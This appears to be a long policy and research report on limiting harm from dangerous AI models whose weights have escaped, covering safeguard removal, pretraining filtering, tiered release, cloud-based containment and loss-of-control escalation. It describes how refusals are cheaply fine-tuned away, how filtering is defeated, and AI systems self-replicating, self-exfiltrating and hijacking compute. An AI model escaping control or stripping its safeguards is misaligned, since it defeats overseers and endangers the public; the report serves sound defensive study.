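# Containing dangerous AI models after release: what a coordinated response can do when recall is impossible

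## What it means for a dangerous model to be out

A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training until the model could write, program and answer questions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Once copies reach machines that the developer does not control, nobody can reliably get them all back. Companies and governments then have to work out how to limit the harm from a model they cannot remove.

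Writers define "dangerous" differently. NTIA's *Public Safety* (2024), a chapter from the US government's telecommunications agency, considered two risks: that a model could help non-experts pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it could automate finding and exploiting software flaws. Barnett's wider definition of "catastrophically dangerous" models, in *The Closing Window* (2026), includes those that could speed up the development of a harmful successor and those that someone could modify into a harmful model. The wider definition fits this subject better because anyone with a model's files can modify it.

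### Weights, hosting and refusals

Training a model takes far more computing hardware than inference, which means running the finished model to get outputs. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run.

Most people who use the strongest models never touch the weights. They use a website or a programming interface, and the model runs on machines that the developer runs or rents. This lets the developer update safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). For example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack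 oversight* (2026). A government worried about a hosted model can also contact the company that runs it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as a model whose access the company can withdraw because it runs under one operator.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Developers have good reasons to publish weights. More people can use the model and adapt it to their own work, and a firm with sensitive data can process it without sending it to an outside company. But the developer can no longer withdraw access or see what people do with the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has none of the powers on Zhang's list over that copy.

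Anyone who holds a model's files can also change whether it refuses harmful requests. When a model is hosted, the host may run software that screens inputs and outputs, and the developer has usually trained the model itself to decline such requests. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening software. The trained refusal comes with the download, but it is stored in the weights, which the holder can change through further training or direct editing. In this report, "safeguard removal" means altering the weights to stop the model from refusing.

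*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove, and NTIA judged in 2024 that modifying an existing model takes far fewer resources than training a new one. In pilot tests published by the Combating Terrorism Center, two models without their safety training complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests. Removing safeguards can degrade a model's performance, and the same article concedes that the outcome is uncertain for the very largest models. For example, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, nobody outside the company could say how well the model's safeguards would hold. But even if removing a safeguard takes effort, only one person has to succeed, because that person can publish the altered copy for everyone else.

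### Three ways for a model to get out

Deliberate publication creates the most holders. On 27 July 2026, the day Kimi K3's weights appeared, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Anyone who wants a published model can hold a copy, including companies, universities, hobbyists, hosting businesses and their customers. A download site's operator may know how many times the site served the files, but cannot know how many copies people made afterwards.

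The developer in this case keeps a few modest powers. It can take down its own copy, publish a safer successor and hope that people switch, or enforce its licence. Willison reports that Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months. A clause like that constrains firms with revenue and lawyers, but does very little to stop an anonymous user who ignores it.

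Leaked or stolen weights start out with few holders, possibly one. The developer keeps running its hosted version and can investigate the breach, bring in the police and ask websites to remove copies. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread while only a limited group has the files, though they would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had passed on copies. How far the weights spread depends largely on who took them. A foreign intelligence service has strong reason to keep a stolen model to itself, so the number of holders stays small, and the developer may not know about the theft. If a leaker posts the files publicly, the situation within days is much the same as after a deliberate release, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

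When a system keeps running outside its developer's control, responders have to deal with a running process as well as a file. Barnett describes future systems that could acquire computing resources, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Researchers call these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. The copies would be on machines that the system had rented or broken into, and the owners of those machines might not know. The developer could still close its own servers, cancel any accounts and passwords it had given the system, and tell others what to look for. Any further action would be up to the owners of the other machines.

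The usual name for this is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition from that year's International AI Safety Report: AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The paper bases its whole response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which seems right, since responders can still act in the first case. The definition excludes an agent that misbehaves for an afternoon until an engineer stops it. Wide spread also does not by itself imply great harm, and Barnett grants that some self-copying systems might spread everywhere and still be far from able to do large-scale damage.

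These cases can overlap in practice. A thief may publish the stolen weights. A system that copies itself out of a laboratory has in effect stolen its own weights, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave it running as an agent unsupervised. Responders may have to act before they know which case they face.

### Why nobody can recall the copies

Recalling a model would mean getting back or disabling every copy. Model weights lack the serial numbers, registered owners and physical bulk that let car makers recall cars with partial success.

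Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual weights) in a format that uses 4 bits for each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes.

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, 11.2 trillion bits take 11,200 seconds to download, or a little over three hours. The real download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes by Willison's figure, and takes about three and a half hours. About half of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which also stores a scaling factor for each block of 32 numbers. So a person can copy one of the largest published models overnight onto a single 2-terabyte drive of the kind sold for laptop backups.

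Copies of a model's weights are exact, so every copy runs as well as the original, and seizing one does not weaken the others. Nothing in an ordinary weights file records who has had it or reports its location. A hosting site can recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, but any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. The Singapore Consensus lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models in circulation as something researchers still need to develop.

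Even if every holder were known and willing to cooperate, they would still have to prove that they had deleted their copies, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. The argument starts with a case that should be easy, in which a single company has trained a dangerous model, never released it, and now wants to show a rival government that it is gone. Training has spread many copies of the weights across many chips, and the company has saved checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Tamper-proof logs of all this would help, but they would not rule out extraction through a side channel, where somebody reconstructs the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer is best placed to carry out such an extraction because it has the machines in its own building, so it may have no way to prove deletion even if it erased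 everything in good faith.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper uses this point to argue that governments should be ready to stop such models from being trained at all. Readers who discount the point for that reason can find the same limit in technical work with no stake in the argument. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic method that lets a device prove, without revealing its model's weights, that it has altered the model in an agreed way and now answers with the altered version. The proof does not cover archived copies of the old model, which may remain on the device, and the paper leaves secure deletion aside as a hard problem that often requires trusted hardware. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which concerns the removal of training data, similarly notes that clearing records from one data store does not establish that they are gone from backups,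 caches, checkpoints or other copies.

It is hard to prove that someone doesn't have a copy of a model, as it is to prove any negative. A person who has a copy can show it by running the model, but a person who doesn't would have to open every disk they have ever had access to, including disconnected ones.

Deleting copies is still useful, even though nobody can certify that the last one is gone. If thousands of holders, such as universities, erase their copies when asked, the model becomes harder to obtain.

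### Terms from incident response

Much of the writing on dangerous models borrows computer security's long-established vocabulary for limiting damage. The standard cycle comes from the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It starts with preparation, moves to detection and analysis, then to containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review of what went wrong. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), folds these phases into six continuous functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). The older sequence is still easier to think with, although NIST drew it up when an organisation could usually finish with an incident in a day or two, and recovery now often takes weeks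 or months.

The terms need some adjustment when the trouble is a loose model:

| Term | In an ordinary computer incident | For a model that is out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Rarely applies | Getting back or disabling every copy |
| Containment | Keeping the incident from expanding, for example by disconnecting an infected machine | Limiting how far the model spreads or what it can reach, while copies still exist |
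| Eradication | Deleting malware, disabling breached accounts, closing the flaws that the attacker used | Removing the last working copy, including dormant ones |
| Hardening | Patching machines and giving users only the privileges they need | Making the likely targets of misuse harder to damage |
| Recovery | Restoring systems from clean backups and checking that they work | Repairing what an attack has damaged, while the model remains out |

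Eradication needs the largest adjustment. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to identify all affected machines "within the organization". A company's security team can do this because it has an inventory, administrator passwords and the authority to switch things off. Nobody has an inventory of the world's computers, or authority over them. The 2012 guide graded incidents by how much effort recovery would take, and its example for the bottom grade, "Not Recoverable", was sensitive data that an intruder has stolen and posted publicly. Published weights belong in that grade. For such cases, NIST advised handing part of the work to a more senior team, which would try to prevent the next breach and warn the people whose data was exposed.

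Containment applies better to a model that is already out. In its 2012 guide, NIST told responders to weigh partial against full containment, and to consider how long a measure had to last, from a few hours to permanently. It also valued containment because it gives responders time to work out a tailored remedy. Slowing a model's spread for some weeks could be worthwhile for the same reason, if somebody uses that time. NIST found that decisions such as whether to disconnect a system are much easier when people have settled the procedure beforehand. Many organisations write these procedures down as playbooks, which Nelson and colleagues describe as actionable steps for particular scenarios. The people who must act when a model is out work for different companies and governments, so their playbook also has to settle who does what, on which signal, and with what authority.

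### A simple accounting of harm

The example below shows one way to compare these measures. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real model.

expected harm per year = holders × attempts per holder per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Suppose 10,000 people hold a dangerous model, 0.1 percent of them try once a year to do serious damage with it, and 5 percent of attempts succeed. That makes 10 attempts and 0.5 successes a year, or an average of one success every two years. Now suppose hosting sites and cloud companies together cut the number of holders by 80 percent, to 2,000. If the people who drop out are as likely to attempt damage as those who remain, attempts fall to 2 a year and successes to 0.1.

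The people who give up their copies may well not be a fair sample of holders. Suppose instead that all 10 attempts come from ten determined people who already have copies on their own disks. The same measures remove 8,000 holders but none of these ten, so there are still 10 attempts and 0.5 successes a year. In the formula, the number of holders falls by four fifths, but attempts per holder rise fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, and the two changes cancel. Multiplying averages misses this because it assumes that people who give up their copies are as dangerous as those who keep them.

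Hardening changes a different term, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If defenders fix enough software flaws to cut that chance from 5 percent to 1 percent, successes fall to 0.1 a year in both versions of the example, whoever makes the attempts. This somewhat overstates the benefit, since determined attackers are presumably also better than average at finding the flaws that remain. Recovery reduces the loss from each successful attack. For example, a hospital that can restore its records in a day loses less than one that needs a month.

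Counting holders is less straightforward than the formula suggests. A business that runs a stripped model as a paid service holds one copy but may have thousands of users, any of whom could make an attempt. Shutting it down could greatly reduce the number of attempts, even though it would remove only one copy.

The value of cutting the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 successes a year depends on how much harm each success does. If successes come independently at these rates, the cut lowers the chance of at least one within ten years from more than 99 percent to about 63 percent. For fraud or ransomware, where the damage adds up case by case, it removes four fifths of the expected harm. For attacks that could kill millions of people, it mostly makes the first one likely to come later.

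## The case that only prevention works

People who think only prevention works are concerned with attacks that could kill millions of people. Delaying the first such attack is a poor substitute for stopping it. Barnett makes a detailed case for their view by asking whether governments that later decided to restrain AI development would still be able to. The answer depends heavily on the difference between the hardware that trains a model and the hardware that runs it.

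### Why training is easier to police than use

A cluster of chips large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide, because satellite images and its electricity supply could reveal it. A small number of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so governments could also track new chips from the factory.

Barnett describes a control regime in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that made the ban easier to evade, and inspect one another, because a dangerous model trained in any country could harm all of them. People could keep using today's models, which Barnett does not count as catastrophically dangerous.

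The regime gets much harder to run if somebody trains a dangerous model and its weights get out. The model runs on a few chips, so governments would have to police inference as well as training. They could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design, on each cluster, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to find and monitor small clusters that they could previously ignore. If the model needs eight chips, for example, a 10,000-chip training cluster could be split among 1,250 places, each able to run it. Governments would have to keep monitoring for as long as copies exist. Barnett concludes that avoiding the training of such models would cost far less.

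A released model that can do AI research could also weaken controls on training. A ban on large training runs works only while dangerous models need large runs. Anyone holding the released model could use it to look for more efficient training methods, which might let them build a dangerous successor on a cluster too small for the ban to cover.

Barnett considers autonomous models the hardest case. A RAND report that Barnett cites explores extreme countermeasures, including disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

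### What governments could and could not reverse

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
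| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need less computation; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of an autonomous model |

Developing a dangerous model gets the same rating as releasing one because a developer cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy. On this view, governments have to act before training finishes.

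The ratings are Barnett's judgements, supported by reasons but not by measurements. They cover whether governments could regain the ability to restrain AI, not how much damage a released model would do or how much of that damage a good response could prevent.

Barnett also marks which developments can cause others. Losing track of chips can lead directly to the training of a dangerous model, and training one can lead to its release. This is why so many of the paper's recommendations concern hardware. It recommends that governments find existing stocks of AI chips, crack down on smuggling and require new chips to report their location. It also recommends steering small buyers towards renting chips in the cloud, which keeps the hardware in a few large data centres. Export controls on chip-making equipment would keep production concentrated, and government-funded research would develop ways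 to tell training from inference without exposing everything a data centre does.

The other recommendations are about knowing when to act. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, and employees who raised concerns would have legal protection. The United States and China would begin exchanging information, since Barnett expects any workable agreement to centre on them. These measures would make it possible to halt AI development later, without halting it now. Barnett wants governments to start early because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

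Prevention of this kind also has a time limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and the chips and the length of the run stay the same:

at 3-fold a year, after five years: 10,000 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 41 chips

at 60-fold a year, after two years: 10,000 ÷ 60² ≈ 3 chips

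A ban on large training runs would work for years at the slow rate but fail almost at once at the fast rate. Barnett accepts this, and says that governments would probably need to restrict some research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. But research is harder to monitor than data centres, and unless those restrictions hold, the ban mostly delays the problem, which is also its supporters' complaint about measures taken after release.

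### Releasing models in tiers

A less drastic form of prevention lets developers train powerful models but limits who gets the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a tiered system. The safer developers could show a model to be, the more openly they could release it.

Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier, and Özcan and colleagues say developers should not release those at all. Government AI safety institutes would lead work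 on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

The tiers differ in what a developer can do if something goes wrong. In a sandbox, the developer keeps the files and can cut off a user. A researcher who has downloaded the weights can copy them, so one careless or malicious person can turn a restricted release into a public one. Meta offered LLaMA only to approved applicants in 2023, and someone posted the files publicly within about a week.

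Tiers also do little if only some developers observe them. Özcan and colleagues point to Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company flagged in 2025 as potentially able to help with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, outperformed Opus 4 on a general benchmark that July. The benchmark did not measure weapons risk, so the comparison is loose. But one company's caution would not stop a biologist with bad intentions if another company published an equally helpful model.

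Some developers now appear to hold back more. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although earlier Qwen models were among the most downloaded in the world. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. China's Ministry of Commerce had just proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, so these companies may be responding to their government more than to any shared safety standard.

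### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Once the weights are public, access tiers no longer help, and the developer has to rely on whatever protection is in the weights. Most such protection is weak because developers usually add it after the model has learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps.

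O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full data and the others on data that left out most documents related to biological threats.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small language model trained to distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the language model and discarded every document with at least two blocklisted terms. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase, inevitably including harmless biology.

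To avoid testing the models on real weapons instructions, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They showed no visible loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

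The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after training. They also didn't regain the knowledge when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

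The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, so an attacker could repeat it for about 100 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per chip-hour. Training for longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding good training material. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars, and a collection of dangerous material could be harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop many amateurs, but it would do less against a state laboratory or anyone who could download a model that somebody else had already retrained.

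### Where filtering fails

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered the questions well. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

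This matters because people increasingly run models as agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, the attacker could have found it without the model. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the difficult part is combining fifty papers into a working plan, which a capable model could do even if none of them were in its training data.

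Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text do not consistently resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because insulting someone takes no specialised knowledge, while a laboratory technique depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents.

Rathi and Radford later improved the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) by filtering individual tokens, because unwanted material often appears inside otherwise useful documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. If that trend continues, filtering will be more useful for the largest models, which people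 worry about most.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing a subject during training, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Between ordinary training steps on filtered data, they added steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

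These models are all small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and a more capable model may be better at inferring the information its developers removed.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has since tried filtering on a model near the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and whose weights it published in early November. The company removed material about hacking from two stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was mid-training, which follows the first broad phase, and the other was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

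The company then compared two versions on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent and the released version scored 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model had scored 33 percent. Filtering therefore reduced the new model's gain over the old one from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

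At least two things probably made the effect so small. First, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3. The filtering therefore came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned. Second, Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general programming skills. Someone who understands software well is already some way towards breaking it, and the same is presumably true of a model. This makes it much harder to remove hacking ability from a model that programs well than to filter out facts about biology.

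The 81 percent score was also measured without any attempt to train the ability back in. *Deep Ignorance* gives some reason to hope that filtering makes such retraining difficult, but its models were never trained on the material in any phase.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the filtering may have worked, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, and an attacker who could use either model would gain little from K3.1 Pro. But the standard allows the cyber capability of open models to rise with the frontier. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that even the filtered model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model out of general release because of its hacking ability.

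So I would be wrong to treat filtering as a fix for hacking on this evidence.

### Does irreversible mean hopeless?

Barnett's argument is strongest on recall and verification. But even if no recall is ever complete, acting after release wouldn't be worth the effort only if the harm were about the same whether a model had ten users or ten million, and whether or not its targets had fixed the vulnerabilities in their software.

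The claim that only prevention works is false for fraud and ransomware, where fewer attackers and better defences mean fewer victims. Barnett does not claim otherwise. He is concerned with governments that want high assurance, and says his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much less assurance. He also recommends some action after prevention has failed. If a company trained a dangerous model, the authorities would monitor what the company ran and watch for attempts to smuggle out the weights.

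The claim is more plausible for models with which a single user could cause a catastrophe, but even then a lot depends on how much computing the catastrophe takes. Barnett grants that if a model is dangerous only when it runs for a long time on a lot of hardware, it may be possible to run it that way only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Someone with the model and eight chips would then be much less dangerous than someone with the model and eight thousand.

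A model might use very little computing power to help someone make a biological weapon, because a few good answers could be enough. Limiting access to chips would do almost nothing to prevent this. But the attacker would still need materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and Özcan and colleagues recommend tighter control of all the ways people acquire them. Though these controls could also fail, they would give the authorities a chance to stop an attack after the model had answered.

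### Could preparation weaken prevention?

A supporter of prevention can accept all this and still object to planning for failure. If ministers believe they have a good response plan, they may be less willing to block a release. Companies may point to the plan as a reason to release a model. Money and attention are also limited, and they may go to emergency exercises because these are easier to agree on than an international ban.

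Özcan and colleagues answer that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't show that governments would manage it. A simple calculation helps to see how much the objection matters. Let p be the chance of a dangerous release without a response plan, q the chance with one, and r the share of the harm that the plan would avoid. The plan reduces expected harm if:

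q × (1 − r) < p

Suppose the chance of release is 10 percent without a response plan, and the plan would avoid 30 percent of the harm from a release. The plan is then worth having unless it raises the chance of release above about 14.3 percent. If it would avoid only 2 percent of the harm, raising the chance to just over 10.2 percent is enough to make things worse. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the objection is most serious for the catastrophes that a response can do least about. For cybercrime, where a response can do much more, the plan would do net harm only if it made governments a good deal more careless.

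Governments need to know what models can do and where the large computing clusters are, whether they want to stop a training run or respond to a leak. Barnett's proposed reporting rules would help with both.

The risk is greater for tiered release, because its thresholds depend on whether people can manage a model's risks. A developer with a better response plan could reasonably move a model into a more open tier, but could not move it back if the plan worked less well than expected. Governments could guard against this by giving a response plan no credit in release decisions until they had tested it in realistic exercises. Even then, they could give it no credit for harms it could not substantially reduce.

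## The case for containment through the infrastructure a model needs

Running a large model takes specialised chips and electricity, and most harmful uses also take a network connection. Many people rent these from companies that can refuse to serve them. Supporters of containment want those companies to cut off the users of a dangerous model that has been released.

The largest models depend most on this infrastructure. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, while an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the files alone would fill 20 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need three servers, or 24 chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts the rent for two H100s at 5 to 8 dollars an hour. At that rate, three servers would cost 60 to 96 dollars an hour, which a criminal group could afford, though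 few groups would own the hardware. The same paper lists smaller models that run on a single older chip for 1 to 2 dollars an hour. The case for containment therefore gets weaker as dangerous abilities move into smaller models.

### Plans for a model that the developer still runs

The first detailed plans were for hosted models. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what an AI company should do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. (This is not the O'Brien of *Deep Ignorance*.) They described five kinds of correction:

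- restricting who can use the model, by banning some users or keeping only approved ones
- limiting how much people can use it, for example by capping prompts per hour
- reducing what it can do, for example by filtering its outputs or shortening the text it can take in at once
- forbidding some uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutting it down

A company could combine several measures short of a full shutdown, which would break every product that customers have built on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use would be much harder.

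The plan follows NIST's incident cycle. In the preparation stage, the company decides which events should trigger which corrections and who may order them. For example, if it found someone using the model to design a new pathogen, it might keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older model. Customers who could not safely lose the service would need a fallback, such as ordinary software or human staff. The company then monitors the model and has to limit false alarms, because staff who get too many start to ignore them. When an alarm is real, the company tells the government and other developers, applies the correction and looks for the cause. It restores the service only after testing the repair, preferably with outsiders involved.

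One of the paper's scenarios shows why authority has to be settled beforehand. A model begins intercepting requests meant for other copies of itself to use their computing power. A jump in customer complaints triggers an automatic shutdown for most users. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that something has hacked the service, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader shuts the model down completely, because the playbook allows it.

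O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

They do include one scenario with a leaked model, called OpenModel. People use it to find ways past the filters on a more capable model that another company hosts. That company cannot repair the filters fast enough, so it withdraws its own model. It then obtains a copy of OpenModel and uses it to train better defences before restoring the service. Nobody acts against OpenModel itself, which stays in circulation. The response is still useful because much of the danger comes from the hosted model, which its developer can fix.

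### Cloud companies as a second point of control

An appendix to the same paper turns from developers to cloud companies. It draws on unpublished work by Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could regulate AI through computing power. It argues that most large-scale use of AI takes place on machines owned by cloud companies, because large models need a lot of memory and renting is usually the cheapest way to get it. A cloud company can therefore do to a leaked model some of what a developer can do to a hosted one. It can identify the customer running the model, help trace where the model came from, and turn it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams compare this with websites that sell illegal drugs, whose owners often stay anonymous while the authorities shut down the servers.

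Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much computing each customer uses, though not necessarily what it is used for. Tracing an attack to a particular server may take forensic work, and in hard cases may require more intrusive monitoring than customers would like.

Checking customers' identities has a similar difficulty. The paper gives the example of checking new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. That would catch someone training a sizeable model, but someone running Kimi K3 on 24 chips would fall far below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover many ordinary businesses. Barnett raises the same objection to policing small clusters, though a cloud company at least knows where its own chips are.

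### When recovery is costly and when it is impossible

The fullest framework for containment is Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which separates "extremely costly" recovery from "impossible" recovery. A response plan is worth writing only for the first kind. For the second, people have to act beforehand to make recovery possible. For example, engineers could design robots to stop working unless humans regularly renew their authorisation, or ensure that operators can always shut down a power station by hand.

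Gruetzemacher identifies five things that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. It might survive in one region with fewer. Robots and factories are presumably included because a system trying to last without human help would eventually have to replace its own hardware. Shutting down data centres would cause the least collateral damage and cutting off power the most, with the others falling roughly in the order listed.

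During containment the system may survive, as long as it cannot act freely.

### Escalation and circuit-breakers

Loss of control can be adversarial, where an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it, or accidental, where no system needs to have that aim. For example, a group of AI agents might interact too fast for people to supervise, or compete for electricity or money until they exhaust the supply. People might also come to depend on AI so heavily that they could no longer switch it off.

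Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic measures that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall steeply. They need to be automatic because faulty software can do damage before managers can meet. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm 440 million dollars in under an hour. A circuit-breaker should also disconnect the systems it protects if it breaks. However, circuit-breakers seem poorly suited to growing dependence, because a change that takes years has no sudden event to trigger them.

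An adversary could wait for a circuit-breaker to reset, so for adversarial cases Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Officials begin with limited measures and move to harsher ones as the threat grows, with more senior people approving each step. They keep each measure in place until they confirm that the threat is gone. Governments could build circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, but preparing to shut down a country's networks would need authority at the level of national security.

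The measures fall into three classes:

| Class | Severity of the incident | Escalation against an adversarial system | Circuit-breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not justify significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches; sandboxes; points at which a human must approve |
| 1 | Justifies significant limits | Splitting or shutting down networks; denying it computing power; a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting national networks; emergency controls on computing power |
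| 2 | Justifies widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries at once; disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

Class 0 extends to disrupting roughly one data centre. How much disruption officials would have to cause depends on how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A very capable system that has just escaped may still depend on a few machines that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this period the self-exfiltration window, and it is the best time to isolate the system. A swarm of less capable agents could be harder to remove if it had already copied itself onto many consumer devices.

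### When a shutdown costs more than the incident

Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Even Class 1 measures could badly damage supply chains if they lasted for days. Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use a class of measures only when the incident's damage is of about the same order as the damage the measures would do.

That rule is a useful brake, but it leaves out how much of the harm a shutdown would prevent and how sure officials are that the threat is real. A fuller test would be:

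chance that the threat is real × harm the shutdown would prevent > cost of the shutdown

Suppose a shutdown would cost 5 billion dollars and would prevent 20 billion dollars of harm if the threat is real. The shutdown is worth ordering if officials are more than 25 percent sure of the threat. If the system has already spread so widely that the shutdown would prevent only 6 billion dollars of harm, they need to be more than 83 percent sure. These invented figures show how a delay can weaken the case for a shutdown even while the total damage is growing.

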